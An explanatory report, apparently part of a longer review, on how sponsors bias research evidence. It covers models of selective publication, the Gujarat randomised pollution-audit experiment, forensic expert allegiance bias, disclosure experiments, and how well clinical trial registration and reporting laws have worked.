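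One weakness of Holman and Bruner's model is that the company knows in advance how each method will turn out. Real companies don't, but they can stop funding a researcher whose results disappoint them. Makers of the heart drugs cancelled their contracts with one researcher after he identified a potentially deadly side effect.

### Publicising misleading results from honest studies

A company may be able to bias the evidence people see without funding any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models selective sharing, in which a company passes on genuine results from independent scientists, but only those that suit it.

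Selective sharing works because small studies often favour the worse treatment by chance. Suppose an established treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one works for 55%, and the company that makes the established treatment wants health officials to doubt the new one. If a study gives the new treatment to 10 patients, there is a 26% chance that fewer than 5 will recover. If ten teams each run such a study, the company can expect between two and three misleading results to publicise. If the teams instead ran a single study of 100 patients, the chance that fewer than 50 would recover would be only 13%, so the company would probably have nothing to publicise.

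In the model, officials consider two possibilities, which here are that the new treatment works for 55% of patients or for 45%. Under Bayes' rule, each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The officials begin as sceptics who are, on average, 25% confident that the new treatment is better. Say the ten studies found 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 recoveries, for a total of 55 out of 100. What an official ends up believing depends on which of these results they hear about:

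| What the official hears | Recoveries minus failures | Confidence that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | +10 | 71% |
| All ten, and the three worst again from the company | +2 | 33% |
| Five studies with 28 recoveries in total, and the three worst from the company | -2 | 18% |
| Only the three worst | -8 | 6% |

The middle two rows assume that officials count a study twice if they hear about it twice, as in the main version of the model. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the company had less influence, especially over officials who heard from many scientists, but the general pattern was the same.

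Over many rounds, the scientists could become more than 99% confident in the truth while the officials became nearly certain of the opposite. These results exclude the runs, at most 10%, in which the scientists didn't reach the truth. The company did best when studies were small, the difference between treatments was slight, and each official heard from few scientists. Adding scientists often made the officials' beliefs less accurate if each official still heard from the same number, because the company had more misleading results to choose from.

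Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the company with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side. The officials still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two studies at random.

Finally, they considered a company that runs its own studies honestly but publishes the results selectively. Its best strategy is to run many small studies. With 1,000 patients, it could expect about 26 misleading results from 100 studies of 10 patients, about one from 10 studies of 100, and almost certainly none from a single study of 1,000. But Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often more effective, because it costs less and readers can't dismiss the studies as company research.

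### Readers who allow for selection

The officials in this model are naive in one respect. They treat the company's three studies as a random sample, although a company that wants to discredit a treatment would obviously pick the worst results. A more careful official would reason that the company would have shared any other study with fewer than five recoveries, so every study it left out must have had five or more. How much this helps depends on how many studies the official knows about:

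| Number of studies the official knows were run | Confidence after seeing only the three worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 10 | 52% |

An official who sees three unfavourable studies but knows that ten were done should become more confident in the new treatment, because only three of the ten were unfavourable. An official who thinks those three are the only studies will be almost sure that the treatment is worse. Even the first official would learn more from seeing all ten, which would raise their confidence to 71%.

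*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a regulator who expects manipulation and correctly allows for it. A researcher wants the regulator to approve a drug that may work in both, one or neither of two cities. In the main example, the drug has a 50% chance of working in each city, and each patient has a 50% chance of being healthy to start with. A patient scores one point for being healthy to start with and one more if the drug works. The researcher reports one patient's score, and the regulator uses it to estimate the drug's average effect across the two cities.

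Suppose the regulator is demanding and approves the drug only if the expected average effect is at least 0.7 points. A score of 0 or 1 is never enough. Whether a 2 is enough depends on what the researcher did:

| What the researcher does | Chance of a 2 | Expected average effect after a 2 | Approved after a 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the city and patient at random | 25% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Checks one city in advance, and uses the other if the drug doesn't work there | 38% | 0.67 | No |
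| Checks one patient's health in advance, and treats another if that one is unhealthy | 38% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Tests a patient in each city and reports the higher score | 44% | 0.71 | Yes |

Choosing the city hurts both the researcher and the regulator. The regulator knows that the drug may work only in the city the researcher picked, so it rejects the drug even after the best possible result. The researcher's chance of approval falls from 25% to zero, and the regulator loses the chance to approve a drug that may well be good. Both would be better off if the researcher could commit to choosing at random. But a simple promise would not be credible, because if the regulator believed it, the researcher would gain by breaking it.

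Treating a healthier patient helps this regulator. A patient can score 2 only if the drug works, so a 2 is as convincing as before, and a working drug now produces a 2 75% of the time instead of 50%. The effects tend to reverse for a lenient regulator, who approves unless the evidence is bad. Choosing the city then helps, because a score of 0 despite that choice shows that the drug works in neither city.

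These results depend on the regulator knowing exactly how the researcher manipulated the trial. A regulator who wrongly believed that the researcher had chosen the city at random would approve the drug after a 2, expecting an average effect of 0.75. The true average would be 0.67, below the regulator's standard.

In a later paper, *Strategic Sample Selection*, the same economists (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studied selection more generally, asking whether the best few results from a larger set are more or less informative than the same number of random ones. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues concluded that selection helps informed readers when random errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

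Suppose a company runs ten identical trials and reports only the best. If the results vary around the true benefit with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the ten will overstate the benefit by 1.54 on average. A reader who knows there were ten trials can subtract 1.54. The corrected result is more accurate than one trial chosen at random, because its error has a standard deviation of 0.59 rather than 1.

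The reader would still be much better off if the company published all ten trials, because their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.32. A reader who thought the company had run only two trials would subtract 0.56 and overestimate the benefit by almost a full standard deviation. According to a 2017 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues, selection can also harm informed readers if extreme results are common, since the best result is then often a fluke.

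### Which firewalls would help

The best firewall depends on what the sponsor selects:

| What the sponsor selects | Rules that would do little | Measures that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Independent statistical analysis, guaranteed publication rights, trial registration, results reporting | Grants from a board that ignores company-funded output; agreed outcome measures |
| Independent studies to publicise | Any rule about sponsored research, including wholly separate funding | Larger studies; reviews that gather all the evidence |
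| Its own studies to publish | Independent statistical analysis | Trial registration, results reporting |

Independent analysis does not reduce industrial selection, because a neutral statistician working from the same data would get the same result. If researchers agreed on outcome measures, such as survival instead of heart rhythm, the company would have fewer favourable methods to choose from, but the whole field might agree on a bad measure.

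Selective sharing is hard to regulate because the company doing it hasn't sponsored anything. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists should combine small studies before publishing them.

The models of informed readers give another reason to register trials, because readers can discount the published trials correctly only if they know how many are missing. The models also suggest that companies sometimes have reason to welcome a firewall, because a rule that prevents manipulation can make a good result convincing enough to win approval from a demanding regulator.

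### What has been tested

Neither team of philosophers fitted its simulation to data from a real field. Weatherall and colleagues write that modelling alone can't establish that tobacco propaganda worked, and they also rely on historical evidence.

Some evidence suggests that researchers select in the ways these models assume. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a study by Allcott of 111 trials of an energy-saving programme across the United States. The company tended to start in places where the programme worked best, and the effects were smaller at later sites. They also cite research by Schulz and colleagues on medical trials that did not properly conceal which group the next patient would join. These trials reported treatment effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials did, which is what we would expect if some doctors steered healthier patients towards the treatment.

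Industrial selection has less direct evidence. A good test would compare researchers' methods before and after they first received company money. Holman and Bruner made this comparison for one prominent heart researcher and found that he advocated the same methods in 1986 as in 1978, but one case isn't enough to tell how common the pattern is.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a model of informed discounting in a laboratory experiment. Participants who played the researcher manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, but those who played the evaluator departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate, although the theory predicts that they sometimes lose, plausibly because the evaluators didn't discount the results enough. Doctors reading a journal face a harder task, because they often don't know how many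 trials a company has left unpublished.

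## Randomised experiments on who pays the expert

Companies choose which trials to fund and whom to hire, so comparing their trials with other people's always leaves some doubt about what caused any difference. An experiment can remove that doubt by choosing at random whom experts work for or which rules they work under. The groups of experts will then be alike on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the difference in clients or rules. The experiments below concern factory pollution, criminal offenders and how people read advice, so they apply to research only as far as it resembles those settings.

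### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, nobody affected by the system thought it worked.

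Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

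Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

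1. The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

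Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check both groups against an independent reading.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in the air. In the repeat measurements, only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it meets the limit without looking suspiciously low.

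Across all the pollutants, auditors working for the plants passed roughly 85% of readings, while the repeat measurements passed 56%. The gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false compliance. The new system cut it by about 80%, according to the estimates of Duflo and colleagues:

| Excess of passes in audits over passes in repeat measurements | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
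|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Water pollutants | 27 points | 11 points |
| Air pollutants | 31 points | -3 points |

The negative figure means auditors passed slightly fewer air readings than the colleges did, which may be due to chance. Some false reporting continued even for air. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

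The experiment also shows that the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because the same firms gave different answers under different terms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading under the new system than at a plant that had hired it. But this comparison uses only the auditors' own reports. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports with the repeat measurements, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval from about -0.04 to 0.35, which includes zero, so this smaller sample doesn't settle the matter alone.

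### The effect on emissions

Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at those under the old system (interval 0.02 to 0.41). Much of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had a record of violations.

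Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which hides that difference.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%, which was also not statistically significant. The board's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than 10 times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they were the ones that cut their pollution, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

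### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants got all four together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor would want a reputation for leniency even if the fee came from a pool. An assigned auditor whose readings nobody checked could take a bribe, or keep the fee and measure nothing.

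There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the new system. At plants under that system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. Neither result comes from random assignment, and the second is tentative. Both suggest that checking matters in its own right, but there is no comparable evidence for the central pool.

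Auditors under the new system also earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, which makes the effect of the pool harder to isolate. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking all the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, so the typical auditor made no extra profit by doing the work. Still, the new fee covered the cost of an honest audit, and the old one didn't. If the pool had paid as little as the plants had, auditors might have kept inventing readings. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package of changes, but it doesn't justify expecting similar results from just paying AI evaluators out of a common pool.

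An Indian policy blog, gulzar05 (2015), objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that firms shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors. It called the old system a "straw-man" and said that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works, such as school buildings. The objection is fair about the direction of the result, but the size of the effect and the plants' response were much less obvious. The blog also accepts that the study gave reformers the momentum they needed.

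The weak baseline matters more when applying the result elsewhere. Gujarat's auditors were paid less than an audit cost to carry out, and almost nobody checked their work. A company running a drug trial for a regulator already has to follow a written plan and hand over its data. Such trials have less outright falsehood to remove, so an 80% reduction would be too much to expect.

### What Gujarat adopted

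The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across Gujarat in 2015, after the High Court approved the change. Its software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays the fee. According to 3ie, as of 2019 the board still did not repeat the auditors' measurements on site, and its own officials reviewed the audit reports. Repeat measurements are one of the two parts of the reform with some separate evidence behind them.

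Later evidence on the audits is discouraging but hard to interpret. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's state auditor (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. It found that the air measurements in those reports didn't match the data from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size of the mismatches or say whether they favoured the plants, so it can't show that false compliance had returned. The board also didn't make the audit reports public, so outsiders couldn't check them.

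In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned to plants at random, but leave the fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. They also allow auditors to do audits commissioned by a plant's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the plants they audit, but don't address the conflict of interest that the payment method can create.

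### Checking a study instead of a smokestack

In Gujarat, a second team could repeat a measurement within days, using the same equipment at the same outlet. Checking a drug trial the same way would mean running it again. Hughes and colleagues cite estimates that a large late-stage trial in the United States costs $12 million to $53 million on average, depending on the disease, so repeating a random 20% of them would be too expensive. Having an independent statistician reanalyse the raw data is cheaper, but it can't correct a weak comparator or a badly chosen dose.

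The auditors also had much less freedom than researchers have. The court had fixed what they reported on and the law set the pollution limits, so the main way to please a client was to report a false number, which sponsors of research rarely need. The Gujarat result is therefore most relevant to how studies are analysed and reported once their design is fixed. It is much less relevant to study design, and it cannot be used to judge which questions a sponsor should fund, because there is no correct answer to compare with the sponsor's choice.

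### Forensic experts who believed they had a side

Many research conclusions depend on judgements that repeating a measurement can't settle. Psychologists and psychiatrists make such judgements in court when they assess how dangerous an offender is. Experts for the prosecution and the defence often disagree, but real cases can't show why. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers deliberately look for experts who they think will support their side. The disagreement could therefore come entirely from selection, with each expert giving the opinion they would have given whichever side had hired them.

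*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem through deception. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, the files covered four offenders, all from real past cases. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk assessment scales.

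Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison rated the offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. The other gaps were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only among some experts. Because the experiment compares the two sides with each other, it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

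The researchers paid both groups, so payment alone doesn't explain the gap. The groups differed in whom the experts thought they were helping. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared, but the participants still didn't think they were biased. A researcher's sincere statement that a sponsor had no influence is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

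In one respect these experts resemble researchers more closely than Gujarat's auditors do, because they were qualified people applying standard methods to ambiguous material, like the Study 329 team deciding whether to classify an event as suicidal behaviour or "emotional lability". But a court openly divides experts into two sides. A university researcher with a company grant has no assigned side, so may feel less pressure to help the sponsor. The pressure could instead be greater, since a grant can support a laboratory for years, while Murrie's experts had only a single job to protect.

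The experiment supports keeping people who make judgements of this kind from knowing which answer would help the sponsor, a fairly easy precaution. In a drug trial, for example, doctors can classify harmful events without knowing which patients took the drug. This wouldn't work for a literature review, because the author can usually tell which conclusion the sponsor would like.

### What disclosure does to readers and advisers

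For disclosure to work, readers must discount by roughly the right amount, and the person disclosing must not respond by exaggerating more.

Kesselheim and colleagues tested how readers of research respond to its funding source. They showed doctors made-up trials of varying rigour, randomly labelled as funded by a drug company, funded by the US government, or with no funding source. Doctors thought less of a trial's methods when the label named a drug company, whether the trial was strong or weak.

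So disclosure changes readers' minds, but distrusting all company trials equally is a crude correction. Suppose two company trials each report a 10-point benefit, and one is accurate while the other overstates the benefit by 6 points. A reader who subtracts 3 points from both will be right on average but off by 3 points on each trial. The doctors also gave the methods lower ratings, though most of the bias seems to lie elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues worry that doctors systematically undervalue company trials. It would be more useful for doctors to ask what the drug was tested against and whether other trials are missing. The experiment also recorded opinions about imaginary drugs, and doctors may behave differently when they treat patients.

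In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, and each got advice from someone who had looked at the jar more closely. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. When advisers had this conflict of interest, only some estimators learned of it.

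Advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $24, and the estimator settles on $22. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the estimator, now more suspicious, takes off $4 instead of $2 and settles on $24, which is further from the true value.

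Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect people to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Ismayilov and Potters later ran a different advice experiment, reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), and found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. So disclosure doesn't always backfire, but this result gives no reason to rely on it as a remedy.

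Both experiments used a simple task in which an adviser could exaggerate without being penalised. Researchers have reputations to protect, and reporting a false number could end a career. The experiments are closer to how researchers word their conclusions, because an author can call a modest benefit "promising" without misreporting anything. Testing whether disclosure makes authors bolder would require an experiment in which they all write up the same data and are randomly assigned to have readers told or not told who paid.

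## What trial registration and reporting laws changed

The evidence on trial registration is weaker than the evidence on Gujarat's auditors because nobody has randomly assigned drug trials to register or not. Studies instead compare trials from before and after a rule took effect, or trials that followed a rule with trials that broke it. Registering a trial in advance, posting its results and having someone check are separate measures, but they were introduced so close together that researchers often can't separate their effects.

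### The rules

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in February 2000. The law required sponsors to register the design and planned outcomes of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but not to report the results.

The editors of leading medical journals went further in 2005. They would publish a trial that started after 1 July of that year only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The editors' only sanction is refusing to publish, which does not deter a company that would rather keep a trial out of the journals.

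A second US law, passed in 2007, covers that case. Whoever is responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post the results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, whatever the results show. Early safety trials are exempt. A detailed rule followed, and sponsors had to comply with it by April 2017. Fines can reach about $10,000 a day. But the law does not regulate how researchers design or conduct trials, as Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* points out. A company that uses a weak comparator still complies fully if it registers the trial and posts the results on time.

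A European Union regulation that has applied since January 2022 makes sponsors apply for permission to run a drug trial through the database that also serves as the public register, so they can't start a trial before registering it. They must also submit a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, and each member state sets its own penalties. The UK has legally required registration and a results summary within a year since April 2026, which is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect.

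### Enforcement and compliance

To enforce the 2007 law, the FDA first sends the sponsor a "pre-notice" asking it to fix the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can impose a fine. It issued the first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By mid-2026, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight notices, sent to five companies, two doctors and a foundation, and no fines. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received notices in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

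Pre-notices have also been rare. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counts 232 in 13 years, or about 18 a year. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials with missing or incomplete results. At the earlier pace, sending a pre-notice for each trial would take more than 160 years.

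The FDA's own analysis found no posted results for 29.6% of the trials that probably had to report them, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. That figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, the FDA didn't disclose the period it examined or the proportions of drug and device trials.

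The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports. Outsiders do some of the monitoring. Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science in Oxford runs a website, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors.

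When the FDA announced its reminders, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". But companies post results more often than other sponsors do, as Hughes and colleagues found for trials in three leading journals. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) uses a much larger sample of about 50,700 completed or terminated drug trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. Its figures imply that results were available for about 50% of the industry-sponsored trials and 36% of the others. The law does not cover every trial on the register, so these are not compliance rates, but they suggest that enforcing the law only against companies would miss much of the problem.

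### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Large publicly funded heart trials began to report far fewer successes at about the time ClinicalTrials.gov opened. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

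Registration could cause such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main result afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 included the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is almost the same rate as before 2000.

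Because a public agency funded all these trials, the drop is not evidence that registration restrains companies. Companies did contribute money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and Kaplan and Irvin found no relation between industry co-sponsorship and whether a trial showed a benefit. But they could hardly have detected one, because only two of the trials after 2000 had no company support, and the records for earlier trials are incomplete. Many journals didn't require authors to disclose company support before 2000.

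### Other explanations for the drop

The later trials did not face tougher comparators. Researchers used a placebo in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones.

Unpublished failures can't explain much of the drop in the success rate after 2000 either. If the true rate before 2000 had also been 8%, the 17 successes would imply about 180 unpublished failures. Kaplan and Irvin searched for the main papers from 84 trials and found that only 10 were unpublished.

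About 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate, such as blood pressure or narrowing of the arteries, as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Surrogates are often easier to improve, but the share of trials that found a benefit fell just as steeply among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of the 14 earlier trials to 1 of the 21 later ones.

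Better medical care is harder to rule out as an explanation. If patients in the placebo group already do well, a new treatment has less to add. Deaths from any cause offer a partial test, because researchers can't easily redefine death to suit a treatment. Of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths, 5 found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. This difference was not statistically significant in Kaplan and Irvin's analysis, but it is weak evidence that the later treatments added less, which registration would not explain.

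The timing also raises doubts about the register's role. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the register before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, and two of those were published in 2000. For most of the 25, registration can't have fixed the primary outcome before the first patient enrolled.

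The drop may have a cause other than registration. The Institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones, and a funder that helps design a trial knows what its main outcome was supposed to be. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't establish the cause. Ten of the 25 later trials also came from just four grants, so they are not 25 independent pieces of evidence, though the drop is too large to dismiss as chance. Less freedom to choose outcomes plausibly explains part of the drop, but the Institute's closer supervision may explain more of it than registration does.

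### Results just past the significance threshold

Decker and Ottaviani looked for a more specific sign that researchers select their results. Without selection, about as many results should fall just short of statistical significance as just past it. But if researchers try analyses until one is significant, or leave out results that narrowly miss significance, more results will fall just past the threshold than just short of it.

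Decker and Ottaviani examined 10,120 results for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials. Researchers had registered 1,206 of these trials only after the trial began. The paper calls these trials "non-preregistered", but all of them were eventually registered, because the data included only registered trials. Among the trials that were registered late, results were about 54% more common just past the threshold for statistical significance than just short of it. The 3,604 trials registered on time showed no significant jump at the threshold.

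Two further results fit the idea that researchers had selected their findings. Secondary outcomes, which matter less to regulators and journals, showed no jump in either group. Most of the jump came from trials that researchers registered long after starting them, when they would have had more chance to see the data.

Late registration could also just be a sign of careless or less scrupulous researchers, who would have selected their results anyway. To test this, Decker and Ottaviani compared late and on-time trials by the same sponsor, adjusting for features such as size, disease and blinding. Among results with a p-value (p) near 0.05, they calculated the share that was statistically significant (p below 0.05). The table shows how much higher that share was in the late trials.

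| Results counted | All trials, unadjusted (95% interval) | Same sponsor, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| p from 0.04 to 0.06 | 7 points (-2 to 16) | -5 points (-27 to 18) |
| p from 0.035 to 0.07 | 9 points (1 to 17) | 14 points (-2 to 29) |
| p from 0.03 to 0.08 | 9 points (2 to 15) | 12 points (-2 to 26) |
| p from 0.027 to 0.087 | 7 points (1 to 13) | 5 points (-6 to 17) |
| p from 0.024 to 0.097 | 5 points (-1 to 10) | 2 points (-8 to 12) |

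Decker and Ottaviani base their main conclusion on the third row, where 63% of results near the threshold were significant in the late trials and about 55% in the others. They chose that range partly by looking at the data. When trials from the same sponsor are compared, the difference in that range is significant only at the 10% level, and it shrinks or reverses in other ranges. Some instability is expected, because narrow ranges contain few results and wide ones dilute any jump at the threshold. But the same-sponsor comparison is too imprecise to show that registering on time changes what a given sponsor reports.

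The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Its sample is only 9.5% of the drug trials that Decker and Ottaviani began with, because the rest did not post exact p-values. They expect more selection among the trials they couldn't test. The method would also miss most of the other ways to favour a sponsor. For example, a drug that easily beats a weak comparator produces a result far past the significance threshold, so nobody needs to adjust anything to reach it.

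### The sponsorship effect after 2005

Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, which is a more direct test of whether registration reduces a sponsor's influence. In trials published up to 2005, a drug's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations larger when its maker sponsored the trial. In later trials, the effect was 0.07. The fall of 0.155 is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.29.

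If registration caused the fall, the effect should be smaller in registered trials. It was zero in those trials and 0.19 in unregistered ones. But a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if registration made no difference, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Among trials comparing the same pair of drugs, the registered ones also took place about ten years later than the unregistered ones, by which time doctors, journals and courts had become more suspicious of company research. The law requiring trial results to be reported passed in 2007, and the sponsorship effect kept falling afterwards. That gradual decline fits equally well with a rule that took years to reach every published trial or a slow change in attitudes. Oostrom acknowledges that she can't separate these explanations. Turner and colleagues' comparison of older and newer antidepressants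 has the same limitation.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Decker and Ottaviani cite Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015), who found no evidence that the journals' registration requirement had reduced publication bias in medicine. They also cite two studies of economics experiments, for which registration is voluntary. In a random sample, Abrams, Libgober and List (2023) found that registration made no difference to signs of selective analysis. Brodeur and colleagues (2022) found no difference in leading journals, except when the researchers had also written a complete analysis plan.

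### Late, vague and altered entries

Registration may sometimes achieve so little because a bare register entry, unlike a complete plan, lets researchers choose their analysis later. ClinicalTrials.gov requires them to name their primary outcomes, but not to explain exactly how they will analyse them. Suppose researchers register an antidepressant trial with "improvement in depression" as its primary outcome. They could use any of three common scales, measure patients after four weeks or eight, and either count or exclude people who dropped out. That gives them 12 possible analyses, any of which would match the register entry.

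Even a precise registry entry can be useless if it is filed late. The harm depends on what the researchers had seen by then. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, when researchers will know very little about the outcome. If they register after the last patient has finished, they may already know all the results.

Late registration remains common, although Decker and Ottaviani found the share of trials registered on time had risen to about 80%. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* (2022) found that researchers had registered only 59% of trials before starting them. The share was 39% to 52% where the sponsor was one of Germany's designated elite universities or had a trial coordination centre at its location, and 62% elsewhere.

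Researchers can also register a trial on time and change the entry later. ClinicalTrials.gov lets them update it at any time and displays the latest version. Earlier versions remain public, but readers have to look for them. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) compared altered and unaltered entries among completed trials and found that changes to the primary outcome were associated with reporting a significant result. Some changes will have had good reasons, such as a measurement that proved impractical. A register that displayed the original outcome beside the current one would show readers at once which trials need an explanation.

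### Posting results and checking them

Registration shows that a trial exists, but correcting the published record requires its results. How much missing results matter depends on why they are missing. Suppose 100 trials are due to report and 50 succeeded. If 30 of the failures never appear, the register will show 50 successes in 70 trials, or 71%. If the 30 missing trials are a random mix of successes and failures, the reported success rate will still be about 50%. The FDA's figure of 29.6% fits either case.

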